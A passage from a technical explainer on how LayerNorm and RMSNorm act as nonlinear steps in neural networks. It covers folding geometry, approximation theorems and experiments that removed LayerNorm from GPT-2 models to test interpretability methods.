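For large t the output is close to 1 − (1 − x²)/(2t²), a parabola that gets flatter with the square of the shift. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*, explain the flattening geometrically. A cloud of points of fixed size takes up a smaller angle, seen from the origin, the farther away it is, so its image on the sphere shrinks to a short and nearly flat arc. They also give a formula. If a vector h gains one extra coordinate with a constant value M, RMSNorm multiplies h by a fixed number times

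(1 + ‖h‖²/M²)^(−1/2)

For a vector of length 1, this factor is 0.89 at M = 2 and 0.995 at M = 10. As M grows, the factor approaches a constant, so the layer approaches a linear map. Ni and colleagues use this to cancel the effect of a normalisation layer in a network that already has an activation function.

In Conjecture's account, folding acts as an approximate absolute value. On the temperature scale from before, "very hot" and "very cold" both land near 1 and typical temperatures land lower, so a single threshold can separate the extremes from the rest. At t = 2 the split is rather lopsided, because a threshold set just low enough to include −0.9 also includes everything above 0.36. At t = 10 the matching point on the hot side is 0.85, which is much more even, but the whole dip is only 0.005 deep. The next layer would need very large weights to use it, and those would also magnify any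 other variation along the same direction.

### Two small networks that learned to fold

Conjecture trained small networks in which u was the only nonlinear step. The first task was to separate two classes of points that form a spiral in the plane. The network had three linear layers with u between them, and each hidden layer had only three neurons, so everything the network does can be drawn.

The first linear layer places the flat sheet of data in three-dimensional space. Unless the sheet passes through the origin, each ray from the origin crosses it at most once, so the first normalisation bends the sheet onto half a sphere but can't fold it. If the network stopped there and cut the sphere with a plane, the boundary between the classes in the original picture would be a straight line or part of a circle, ellipse, parabola or hyperbola, none of which can separate a spiral. The sheet is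 already curved when it reaches the second normalisation, so a shift can put two parts of it on the same rays, and normalising then lays one over the other.

Conjecture followed the data through the trained network by interpolating from the raw points to the first layer's output and then to the second's. At the end, one class formed a cap on the sphere and the other a ring around it. The last linear layer needs only one plane to slice off the cap, although Conjecture describes the two classes as "more-or-less" separable.

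The second task was harder, and its network had more layers. Conjecture divided a sphere into eight parts and put neighbouring parts in opposite classes. If these are the eight octants cut out by the three coordinate planes, a point's class depends on the sign of the product xyz. Folding along a diagonal plane such as x = y keeps the classes apart, because reflection in that plane swaps x and y and leaves the product unchanged, so each octant lands on one of its own class. Folding positive x onto negative x would put opposite classes on top of each other. The trained network made the classes almost linearly separable, and the animation shows it folding up the sphere in the process.

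In both tasks the loss dropped abruptly, and on the sphere it did so several times. Conjecture offers two tentative explanations, which may both be true. One is that folding makes the network's output very sensitive to its weights. For example, because of the jump at t = 1, changing the shift from 0.99 to 1.01 moves the point at x = −1 across the full width of the circle. The other is that training has to cross regions where the gradient is small but not zero before it reaches steeper ones.

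There isn't much evidence for either explanation. Small networks with ordinary activation functions also show plateaus followed by sudden drops, so the drops alone aren't evidence of folding. A better test would compare the layers' outputs just before and just after a drop to see whether a fold had completed. A commenter asked why the post had no pictures of the activations at the plateaus, which would have provided half of that comparison. The experiments do show that gradient descent can find solutions of this kind in three dimensions. What networks of this type can do in principle is a question for theory.

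### What changes in 768 dimensions

The formulas for stretching and folding hold in any number of dimensions, provided the vector starts with length 1. The term 1 − x² is then the squared length of the part of the vector perpendicular to the chosen direction. However, x is typically smaller in higher dimensions. The root mean square of a coordinate of a random unit vector is 1/√d in d dimensions, which is 0.71 on a circle (d = 2) and 0.036 for d = 768.

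At that size, stretching is almost linear. A stretch of 5 changes a coordinate of 0.036 to 0.178, about 1.5% less than the 0.180 it would reach without normalisation. The difference grows to 12% for a coordinate three times the typical size, but only about one random vector in 370 has a coordinate that large along a given direction.

Folding works less well. With a shift of 2, the turning point is at x = −0.5, about 14 times the typical size of a coordinate, so random vectors essentially never reach it. Between x = −0.036 and x = 0.036, the output rises from 0.891 to 0.898 in almost a straight line. Moving the turning point to −0.036 would take a shift of about 28, and the fold would then be less than 0.001 deep. In high dimensions, a random cloud of points therefore either does not reach the fold or is so far from the origin that the fold is nearly flat.

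If a vector's 768 coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution, its length varies by only about 2.6% from one vector to the next, so dividing by the length is almost the same as dividing by a constant. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this effect to save computation by replacing normalisation with multiplication by a number that doesn't depend on the input. The assumptions behind the mathematical result may fail during training, as the paper acknowledges, but the lengths may still vary little in practice. Interpretability researchers make a similar assumption when they use the frozen-scale approximation, which treats the normalisation scale as a constant.

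Real activations are not random clouds, though, and there are two ways for the effect to become large again.

When one direction is stretched by a factor t, the departure from linearity depends roughly on t²/d. A stretch of about √d, which is 28 for GPT-2 Small and 64 for a model with d = 4,096, gives that direction as much squared length as all the others together. In GPT-2 Small, a typical coordinate of 0.036 then goes to 0.71, deep into the curved part of the function. Smaller stretches are enough if the data already vary mostly in a few directions, because the relevant number is then closer to the count of those directions than to d. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) gives some reason to expect such data. In GPT-2 Small, the variance of the residual stream follows a power law across directions, with a few directions carrying far more than an equal share.

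Vectors for different tokens often share a large component, which moves the whole cloud away from the origin, as the shift does in folding. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Mu and Viswanath that trained word embeddings share a dominant mean direction and a few other strong directions that encode word frequency more than meaning. Of the six recent language models it compares, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as uneven in this respect as the next most uneven.

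If the shared part is t times as long as the part that varies, the cosine similarity between two random tokens averages roughly t²/(1 + t²). A shift t greater than 1 therefore means an average similarity above one half. Similarity that high doesn't produce a fold by itself, because the varying part must also reach far enough along the shared direction. A large component that never varies makes the layer more linear for everything else, as the formula from Ni and colleagues implies.

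The nonlinear effect is strongest when a large component is present for some tokens and absent for others. Normalisation shrinks the rest of the vector about tenfold when this component is ten times as long as the rest, but leaves the rest at full size when the component is absent. A single component can therefore shrink everything else in a later layer's input.

Trained models do contain such components, called massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes them as a handful of coordinates that reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at a single token position. Which coordinates become massive seems to be a matter of chance. Three training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in random seed had none of their top three coordinates in common. The overall scale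 of the activations also depends on the training settings. It kept rising when McClendon and colleagues switched off weight decay near the peak, and fell when they left it on.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these coordinates through the Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers add the huge values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and a few late layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, counting attention and MLP layers separately, the 4th of 64 layers adds them and the 62nd removes them. In between, normalisation turns the affected tokens into nearly the same vector, with a few large entries and little else. This is an extreme case of stretching, in which points are pushed so far towards one pole that the next layer receives almost no other information about them.

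*Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* reports a different pattern in GPT-2 Small, where the same few coordinates are outliers across the tokens of a sequence and from block to block. Outliers this steady behave more like the constant M, so they should make normalisation more linear. Large coordinates alone therefore don't show that a model uses the nonlinearity. Only experiments that remove or freeze the normalisation in trained models can settle whether it does.

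Unlike a transformer, Conjecture's small networks also apply a linear layer to the whole vector immediately before the normalisation u, and this layer can stretch or shift it. A Pre-Norm transformer has no matrix between the residual stream and the normalisation, and earlier layers can only add to the stream. To stretch a direction by 5, they must read what is there and add four more copies of it, or write the feature at a large scale to begin with. Models that normalise each layer's output, such as OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, are closer to the small networks because a learned matrix comes immediately before that normalisation, but the matrix acts only on that layer's contribution, not on the whole stream.

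### Directions, polytopes and other nonlinearities

Conjecture presents this work partly as a criticism of the two older pictures, features as directions and networks as collections of polytopes, which it argues are "unhelpful, or even harmful" for understanding normalisation. Normalising a vector keeps its direction but bends straight lines and flat planes, including the boundaries of polytopes, so someone who thinks only in directions would miss the change. For example, the line y = 1 becomes a half circle, and evenly spaced points on the line crowd towards the half circle's two ends.

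A reply from July 2023, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, uses the same fact to argue in favour of directions. Without normalisation, moving outwards along one direction can take a vector through several polytopes, so the direction has no single meaning for the layer. LayerNorm maps every vector along that ray to the same point before the MLP layer, so the layer applies the same affine map to all of them. The layer still has polytopes, but they are now regions on the surface of a sphere.

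The argument is correct for whole vectors, but interpretability researchers usually care about a feature that is one component among many. Adding other features to the vector changes its direction and can push it into another region. A commenter raised this objection, and the post's author agreed. LayerNorm keeps a feature's direction fixed but not its size, so Conjecture's complaint is strongest as a point about sizes. Directions alone don't capture how one feature changes the size of another.

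Conjecture also claims that its methods and intuition extend to nonlinearities other than LayerNorm, and planned follow-up work to show it. The vocabulary carries over easily to ReLU. Two ReLU neurons can compute an exact absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and so fold a line at zero. But that fold is sharp, and its depth doesn't depend on the other coordinates, whereas the folds of normalisation are smooth and involve the whole vector. Describing both as folding is therefore not enough to show that one theory covers them.

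### Another meaning of "folding"

Recent work on transformers also uses "folding" in the sense it has in chaos theory, where stretching pulls nearby paths apart and folding keeps them within a bounded region. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) applies this theory to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Jaca and colleagues computed how each part of the model responds to a small disturbance, and found that attention and MLP layers can enlarge the disturbance at every depth. They attribute the folding to normalisation, because it removes the part of the disturbance that points along the vector being normalised and divides the rest by the normalisation scale.

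Folding in this sense happens at every input and concerns small differences around a point. It involves no shift, and no two distant parts of the data end up on top of each other. Folding in Conjecture's sense concerns the whole data set and happens only if the data lie off-centre. Both effects occur because normalisation sends all points on a ray to one place, which removes outward differences everywhere and merges the near and far sides of a shifted circle.

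The model has 1,536 dimensions, so removing the outward part of a random disturbance takes away only about 0.07% of its squared length. Nearly all the shrinking therefore comes from the division. Jaca and colleagues point out that the outward part remains in the model because the residual stream carries it forward.

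## How much can a network compute if normalisation is its only nonlinear step?

Conjecture's small networks separated the classes in a spiral and in an eight-part sphere using only linear layers and normalisation. Researchers at Beihang University in Beijing have studied in several papers whether networks of this kind can do the same for any data. The answer depends on how the normalisation layers are arranged. A deep stack of very narrow ones can fit any labels, and many small ones side by side can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. A single LayerNorm between two linear layers can't do this, however wide it is.

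The theorems concern networks that alternate affine layers with LayerNorm without its gain and bias. Most of the theorems set ε to zero.

### Separating two classes better than a linear map can

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) begin *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* by proving that LayerNorm is nonlinear. Doubling an input leaves the output unchanged, which is enough to show this, but their longer proof also shows that LayerNorm can pull two classes of points further apart than any linear map can.

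They measure separation with sums of squares. For a set of points, SS is the total squared distance of the points from their mean, and

SSR = ( SS(class 1) + SS(class 2) ) / SS(both classes together)

The ratio is near 0 for tight clusters that are far apart and near 1 for classes that overlap. If one class has points at 0 and 2 and the other has points at 10 and 12, the ratio is (2 + 2)/104, or about 0.04. In several dimensions, a linear map can lower the ratio by shrinking the directions in which the classes overlap. An eigenvalue calculation gives the lowest ratio that any linear map, and therefore any stack of linear layers, can reach. Ni and colleagues prove that one LayerNorm between two linear layers can reach a lower ratio, as long as a certain derivative, which depends only on the data, is not zero.

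That condition excludes cases where the two classes have the same mean, because the derivative is then zero. XOR is one such case, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) in one class and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the other. The paper solves XOR separately, with a construction that normalises once. Rotating the points by 45 degrees puts the first class at (0, 0) and (0, 1.41) and the second at (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). An affine map then sets the second coordinate of every point to 0.5. Dividing each point by its length sends the first class to (0, 1) and the second to (−0.82, 0.58) and (0.82, 0.58). A single threshold on the second coordinate then separates the classes.

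This construction normalises two coordinates without subtracting a mean. LayerNorm can do the same with three coordinates, because the subtraction uses up one dimension.

### Fitting any labels with three neurons per layer

The main theorem of the 2024 paper extends this to any data set. For any m different samples, each given either of two labels, some network with three neurons per layer and at most m − 2 LayerNorms classifies every sample correctly.

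The proof is an algorithm that computes the weights. The first layer projects all the samples onto a line, in a direction that keeps them apart. Each round then merges two points of the same class:

1. Take the leftmost point and the nearest point to its right with the same label.
2. Shift the line so that the midpoint of this pair is at horizontal position 0, and raise it to a height h equal to half the distance between them.
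3. Normalise, which bends the line into an arc of the unit circle.
4. Keep only the height of each point on the arc. A point at horizontal position t ends up at h/√(t² + h²).

Suppose the points 0, 1, 2 and 4 have the labels A, B, A and B. No single threshold separates the classes. The first round pairs 0 with 2, so the midpoint is 1 and h is 1. Both A points move to 0.71, and the B points move to 1 and 0.32. The second round pairs the two B points, with a midpoint of 0.66 and h = 0.34. Both B points move to 0.71, and the merged A points move to 0.99. After two LayerNorms, a threshold of 0.85 separates the four samples by class.

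Points merge here when the next linear layer flattens the arc, laying its left half over its right half. The normalisation itself merges nothing, because the line misses the origin. In Conjecture's folding the normalisation does the merging, but the effect on the data is similar. All the points between the chosen pair belong to the other class, so some of them can coincide without harm. Points to the right of the pair end up lower on the arc than the pair.

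With three or more classes, a merge can wrongly combine two differently labelled points between the pair if they are equally far from the midpoint. Ni and colleagues add another LayerNorm before each merge to make these distances unequal, for a total of at most 2m LayerNorms.

The theorem also gives a lower bound on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a type of network can label in every possible way. With three neurons per layer and L LayerNorms, the VC dimension is at least L + 2. GPT-2 Small passes each vector through 25 normalisation layers, so the bound for a width-3 network with that many LayerNorms is 27 points, far fewer than real data sets contain. The bound applies only to width 3, and Ni and colleagues call their capacity results very loose. The construction essentially memorises the data, using about one layer per sample and every label to set the weights,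 so it gives no reason to expect correct answers on new data.

### One LayerNorm as a step function

Language models are wide and fairly shallow, so what LayerNorm can do with width matters more. *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts with a unit of two coordinates. An affine layer turns a number x into the pair (x, −x). LayerNorm's output for two coordinates depends only on which is larger, so it is (1, −1) for x = 0.3 and (−1, 1) for x = −40. The first coordinate is the sign of x. Feeding in (x − 2, 2 − x) instead moves the jump from x = 0 to x = 2.

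Step functions add up to a staircase, which can approximate any curve with a limited slope. If a function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a slope of at most L, the paper shows that ⌊L/(2e)⌋ + 1 of these units are enough to keep the error below e everywhere, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For x², whose slope reaches 2, an error below 0.1 takes 11 units, or 22 neurons. Ten of the units make the jumps and one supplies a constant.

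The exact step requires ε to be zero, because a positive ε smooths out the jump. A step function also has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets no signal from it. A unit of three coordinates avoids both problems. The paper proves that, even when ε is not zero, this unit can exactly compute x/√(x² + 1), the S-shaped curve produced by normalising the pair (x, 1).

### Why a single wide LayerNorm is not enough

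The 2025 paper uses the function cos(πx) between x = −2 and x = 2 to prove that a single LayerNorm over thousands of neurons can't do what many small ones do.

As x increases, the output of the first affine layer moves along a straight line, and subtracting the mean keeps it straight. In any number of dimensions, this line and the origin lie in one plane, so dividing each point by its length bends the line into a half circle. The final affine layer measures position along one direction, so the network's output can switch between rising and falling at most once as x increases. If the line passes through the origin, it maps to two opposite points instead of a half circle, and the output is a step function.

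The function cos(πx) equals 1 at −2, −1 at −1, 1 at 0 and −1 at 1. To keep its error below 1, a network's output must be positive, negative, positive and negative at those points, so it must change direction at least twice. No network of this kind can do that, so its error reaches at least 1 somewhere, which is no better than always outputting 0. Adding neurons does not help, because the line stays in one plane.

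### Many small LayerNorms side by side

Splitting the neurons into groups and normalising each group separately removes this limit. The 2025 paper proves that such a network, with one hidden layer and groups of at least three neurons, is a universal approximator, meaning that with enough groups it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The proof uses one group for each neuron of an ordinary network with the activation x/√(x² + 1), and it is a classical result that such networks are universal approximators. With RMSNorm, groups of two are enough because it doesn't subtract the mean.

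The guarantee weakens as the number of inputs grows. For functions of k inputs with bounded slopes, the error bound shrinks like N^(−1/k) for N groups, so halving it with eight inputs takes 256 times as many groups. Networks with ordinary activation functions have the same kind of bound. A network with grouped normalisation can also approximate a given ReLU network as closely as desired, using twice the depth and nine times the width if each group has three neurons.

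The 2024 paper also compares grouped and ungrouped LayerNorm by adding up the squares of all the second derivatives of the layer's outputs. This total is zero at every input only for an affine function. With groups of four, it is at least d/8 times as large as for one LayerNorm over all d coordinates, which is at least 96 times for d = 768. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume this total is a good measure of nonlinearity. The result does agree in direction with the arithmetic of stretching, since stretching is almost linear in 768 dimensions but strongly curved in four.

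### LayerNorm next to an ordinary activation function

Real networks also have activation functions, and adding normalisation could instead reduce what they can compute. In *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*, Ni and colleagues insert a normalisation layer directly before or after the activation function in a network with one hidden layer of N neurons. They ask how many extra neurons the network then needs to approximate its original function on a bounded set of inputs.

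| Place of the normalisation | Activation function | Extra neurons, RMSNorm | Extra neurons, LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the activation | unbounded, such as ReLU or GELU | 1 | 2 |
| After the activation | bounded, such as tanh | r | 2r |
| Before it, with a learned gain | any continuous function | 1 | 2 |
| Before it, without a gain | ReLU | 1 | 2 |
| Before it, without a gain | other continuous functions | r | 2r |

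The number r grows as the permitted error shrinks. The single extra neuron holds a large constant M, which flattens the normalisation as described in the previous section. If M is about seven times the length of the vector of the other neurons' values, the scaling error is 1%. A bounded activation function can't produce a large constant, so many neurons with moderate constants have to replace the single neuron.

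In the worst case, RMSNorm needs at least one extra neuron and LayerNorm at least two. Ni and colleagues show this with a layer that must reproduce every point of a ball in N dimensions. If RMSNorm acts on only N neurons, at least one line segment of length 1 inside the ball ends up on a single ray. Normalisation sends the whole segment to one output, so the error is at least one half. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes another dimension, so it fails even with N + 1 neurons.

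Without a learned gain, normalising before the activation can make a network's output constant. For example, if the activation function outputs zero until its input exceeds 10, every neuron in a layer of up to 100 outputs zero, because no coordinate of a normalised vector with d entries can be larger than √d. A learned gain avoids this by scaling up the activation's inputs. With RMSNorm, two neurons are then enough for a target network with one hidden neuron, and with LayerNorm, three are enough.

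With these extra neurons, or a growing number of them where the table has r, any universal approximation theorem for ordinary one-layer networks carries over to the normalised ones. Ni and colleagues tested randomly generated networks with 4 to 32 neurons, and the errors shrank about as fast as predicted. They set all the weights by formula, so the experiments don't test whether training would find them. The theorems also exclude residual connections and a fixed ε. A Pre-Norm transformer also differs from these networks because the matrix that feeds the neurons sits between its normalisation and its activation function.

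### What training finds

An existence theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent can find them. Both earlier papers tested whether it can by training networks on images with random labels. A network can fit random labels only by memorising the images, so its training accuracy is a rough measure of how much it can fit in practice.

The 2024 experiments used networks with 256 neurons per layer and no activation functions. The table shows the best training accuracy on two standard sets of small images, for which random guessing is about 10% accurate.

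| Network | CIFAR-10, random labels | MNIST, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 18.5% | 15.4% |
| Linear layers and LayerNorm | 55.9% | 19.4% |
| Linear layers and grouped LayerNorm | 100% | 100% |

Training therefore does use LayerNorm's nonlinearity when no other is available, but it falls far short of fitting every label. This is consistent with the theorem, which would allow tens of thousands of layers for data sets of this size. On MNIST the shallower networks with LayerNorm didn't beat the linear classifier, and Ni and colleagues note that training may not have reached the best weights. Groups of two neurons did much worse than groups of eight, as expected if each pair can output only a sign and so passes back almost no gradient.

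The networks can also learn from correct labels. A convolutional network without activation functions classified 62.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly with LayerNorm and 86.7% with a grouped version of LayerNorm. With batch normalisation, which acts as an affine map after training, it reached 39.3%.

The 2025 paper comes closest to a language model by testing a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image as a language model processes tokens. Ni and colleagues replaced the GELU in its MLP layers with grouped LayerNorm, leaving normalisation and softmax as the only nonlinear steps. In the best settings, average accuracy on 20,000 randomly labelled images, which tests memorisation, rose from 48.2% to 73.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell slightly, from 71.6% to 69.7%.

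Language models rarely normalise in separate groups, the arrangement that works best in these results. A few sequence models, such as RetNet and Mamba-2, do so, but the standard layout treats the whole residual vector as one group, which is the case where LayerNorm is weakest. Standard models also have neurons with activation functions, so there is much less pressure in training to use normalisation for nonlinear computation than there was in these networks.

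## Do trained language models use the nonlinear part of normalisation?

GPT-2 models use the nonlinear part of normalisation a little and can learn to do without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the normalisation scale with a constant everywhere in four GPT-2 models. After brief further training, the models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. But they lost one way of adjusting their confidence, and the largest failed badly on a few unusual documents. These experiments cover only GPT-2, and the 2026 evidence on newer models is less direct.

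### Folding the weights and freezing the scale

Interpretability researchers usually fold the mean subtraction, gain and bias into the weights of the next layer, which is exact. They then freeze the scale, which is an approximation.

Folding works because a matrix W, usually with a bias b, reads the output of each normalisation. With G for the diagonal matrix of gains and P for the projection that subtracts the mean,

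W · LayerNorm(x) + b = (1/σ) · (W G P) x + (Wβ + b)

The matrix W G P and the vector Wβ + b are the same for every input, so they can replace W and b. Only the factor 1/σ depends on the input.

Researchers freeze that factor in two ways. To trace what each part of a model contributed to one output, they record σ at every position as the model produces that output, then hold it at those values. To get a layer that is linear for all inputs, they replace σ with its average over a sample of text.

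The table shows when freezing the scale is accurate for the vector (3, 1, −1, 1), which has a scale of √2 and a normalised form of (1.414, 0, −1.414, 0). It gives the output after adding a second vector to the original vector, with a gain of 1 and no bias.

| Vector added | Output with the scale frozen at √2 | True output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.1, 0, −0.1) | (1.414, 0.071, −1.414, −0.071) | (1.412, 0.071, −1.412, −0.071) |
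| (0, 2, 0, −2) | (1.41, 1.41, −1.41, −1.41) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (2, 0, −2, 0) | (2.83, 0, −2.83, 0) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) |

The frozen output equals the true output multiplied by the new scale and divided by the frozen one. If the added vector is perpendicular to the centred vector, the scale grows by 0.5% when the added vector is a tenth as long, by 12% when it is half as long and by 41% when they are equally long. In the last row, the added vector points along the centred vector, so the true output stays the same while the frozen output doubles.

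Freezing the normalisation scale at its recorded value is therefore safe for studying small parts of a long residual vector. Freezing it at an average also requires different tokens to have similar scales.

### How much the scale varies

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) cites earlier measurements and reports that the scale σ varies little between texts in GPT-2 Small. The exceptions are the first token of a prompt and end-of-text tokens, where σ is much larger. Gupta and colleagues' measurements in GPT-2 XL fit this pattern, since the longest vector they recorded was about 30 times the average length.

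*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also finds little variation in the length of residual vectors within a layer. The ratio of the standard deviation of the lengths to their mean depends on d as expected for random vectors in high-dimensional space. Massive activations make vectors longer, but they account for little of the variation because they are roughly constant across inputs.

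Even a small variation in length could carry useful information. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) partly tests this by training probes (simple linear maps) to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from residual vectors before and after normalisation. At the best depth for each, the probes recovered 77.6% of the links between words from the raw vectors and 77.4% from the normalised ones. The scores differed by more than 1.5 percentage points only in the deepest layers, where the vectors grow sharply. Length therefore seems to add almost no information about syntax. However, a probe only measures what can be read from a vector, so these results don't show how the model uses the vector.

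### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

A more direct test is to freeze the scale in a trained model and measure how much the loss increases. When Heimersheim froze the scale in every layer of GPT-2 Small at once, the loss either overflowed or stayed far above 20. Assigning equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Freezing the scale a few layers at a time while continuing to train the model worked, and Baroni and colleagues developed that approach into a procedure for all four sizes of GPT-2.

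Their replacement layer keeps the mean subtraction, the gain and the bias, but divides every vector by the same number, the average of σ over the tokens in a training batch. They kept updating this average as training changed the model, and fixed it when they replaced the layer.

Baroni and colleagues first replaced the normalisations before the MLP layers, from the first block to the last. GPT-2 has one normalisation before each attention layer, which they split into a copy for the queries and keys and a copy for the values because this made training more stable. They replaced the query-key copies next, then the value copies, and finally the normalisation before the unembedding. GPT-2 Small had 37 normalisations to replace, counting the copies separately. They replaced these between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run, with two or three steps between replacements. GPT-2 XL had 145, and its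 run took 800 steps. At about half a million tokens per step, the runs used roughly 157 million tokens for GPT-2 Small and 413 million for GPT-2 XL, which has 12 times as many parameters.

The training also included an auxiliary loss, a penalty added to the usual prediction loss:

λ · average of (σ − σ̂)²

Here σ is the scale at one position just before the unembedding, and σ̂ is the average scale there, excluding first and end-of-text tokens. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, from 0.1 in the two smaller models down to 0.01 in XL. The penalty pushes all positions, including the first, towards the same scale, which makes division by a constant more accurate. An earlier version without the penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

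The further training on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, could by itself have changed the models' performance, so Baroni and colleagues trained control models for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in place and without the auxiliary loss. They tested all the models on held-out OpenWebText and on the Pile, a more varied collection that includes code and legal documents. The table gives losses, where lower is better, and uses a filtered version of the Pile that leaves out sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

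| Model | Test text | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | OpenWebText | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Small | Pile, filtered | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | OpenWebText | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Pile, filtered | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | OpenWebText | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 Large | Pile, filtered | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
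| GPT-2 XL | OpenWebText | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |
| GPT-2 XL | Pile, filtered | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models without LayerNorm had a loss 0.009 to 0.067 higher than their controls, so their perplexity was about 1% to 7% higher. Their loss on the filtered Pile was up to 0.096 higher than that of the original models, but some of that increase came from the further training. In GPT-2 Large, the loss rose by 0.081 in the model without LayerNorm and by 0.073 in the control.

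These differences are small but not trivial. Heimersheim roughly estimated that a 0.05 increase in loss is equivalent to training a model with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million, and did not expect developers to remove normalisation from models they deploy. Baroni and colleagues found that longer training didn't close the gap to the controls, so they concluded that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit.

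### Failure on three documents

On the unfiltered Pile, the gap in loss between the models without LayerNorm and their controls grows with model size, from 0.034 for Small to 0.083 for Medium and 0.127 for Large. For XL, the average loss is 130.2 without LayerNorm and 2.47 for the control.

Three of the 10,000 test sequences caused the failure in XL. Two contain computer code, and the third comes from a court document. The failures began at a tab, a form feed or a line break, in contexts that OpenWebText does not contain. In the court document, the loss first passed 50 at a form feed and later climbed into the thousands. Individual tokens in the three sequences had losses of up to about 5 million. The median loss over all test tokens was 1.09, close to the original XL's 1.01.

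A model with LayerNorm can't fail in this way. Its last normalisation puts every vector on an ellipsoid of fixed size, so the logits can't exceed a bound that depends only on the gain, the bias and the unembedding. If the denominator is a constant instead, a vector that is 1,000 times too long produces logits about 1,000 times too large. Earlier layers have the same problem, since each can receive an oversized input and add an oversized output to the stream.

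Training on more varied text might have prevented these three failures, but it wouldn't restore the bound. The most common token the filter excludes is the tab, which is ordinary in computer code. The low losses in the table therefore apply to text similar to the training data, and the division matters most on text unlike it.

### Direct logit attribution

Removing LayerNorm also lets researchers check how much error interpretability methods introduce by freezing the scale. The simplest such method is direct logit attribution, which splits a logit into contributions from the model's components. Each contribution is the vector that the component added to the residual stream, divided by the recorded final scale and multiplied by the unembedding. The contributions add up to the logit, apart from a constant from the bias.

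This method approximates the direct effect, which is the change in the logit when one subtracts the component's vector from the final residual vector and normalises again with the new scale.

A component's direct logit attribution can be zero even when its direct effect is large. Suppose that component A writes (2, 0, −2, 0), component B writes (0, 1, 0, −1), and a token's row in the unembedding is (0, 1, 0, −1). Their sum has a scale of 1.58, so the token's logit is 2/1.58, or 1.26. Direct logit attribution assigns all of this to B and none to A, because A's vector is perpendicular to the token's row. Without A, the scale would be 0.71 and the logit 2.83. The direct effect of A is −1.56, entirely because A makes the vector longer.

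Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They defined the error as the average size of the discrepancy divided by the average size of the direct effect. The error was 49% in the original model, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%, and 58% in the control. It had to be 0% in the model without LayerNorm, and was, because nothing nonlinear remains between the final residual vector and the logits.

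An error of 49% seems large given how little the scale varies. One reason is that a change in scale multiplies the whole logit, while the head's own contribution may be tiny. If a token's logit is 30, a 1% change in scale moves it by 0.3, which can easily exceed one head's contribution to that logit.

Part of the error may also be harmless. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so if every logit is near 30, shifting them all by about 0.3 hardly changes them. Baroni and colleagues measured only the correct token's logit, so their error includes such shared shifts. The error in the difference between two tokens' logits could be smaller.

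### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures how much an activation in a model matters for the correct answer. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, where it behaves correctly, and on a corrupted prompt, where it doesn't. The researcher then reruns the corrupted prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the clean run. Each activation tested requires a separate run.

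Attribution patching estimates the same effects from two forward runs and one backward run. It multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient of the output:

estimated effect = gradient at the corrupted activation · (clean activation − corrupted activation)

This estimate is good for small changes but can be poor for large ones. LayerNorm is a plausible cause when the estimate fails, because its derivative ignores any change along the vector being normalised. For example, suppose that, after centring, the corrupted vector is (2, 0, −2, 0) and the clean one is (−2, 0, 2, 0). Their difference lies along the corrupted vector, so the gradient predicts no effect, but the normalised output changes sign.

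Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing LayerNorm improves the estimate. They patched the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small, using 480 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. One example is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The estimates were no better without LayerNorm, with an average improvement across layers of −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082).

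They conclude that other nonlinear steps probably limit the accuracy. Each patch in this test replaces the entire residual vector at one position, which is a large enough change that the attention softmax and the GELUs could also cause errors. LayerNorm could still be a source of error in the original model, since the model without it might have developed other sources during the further training.

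### Shorter first tokens

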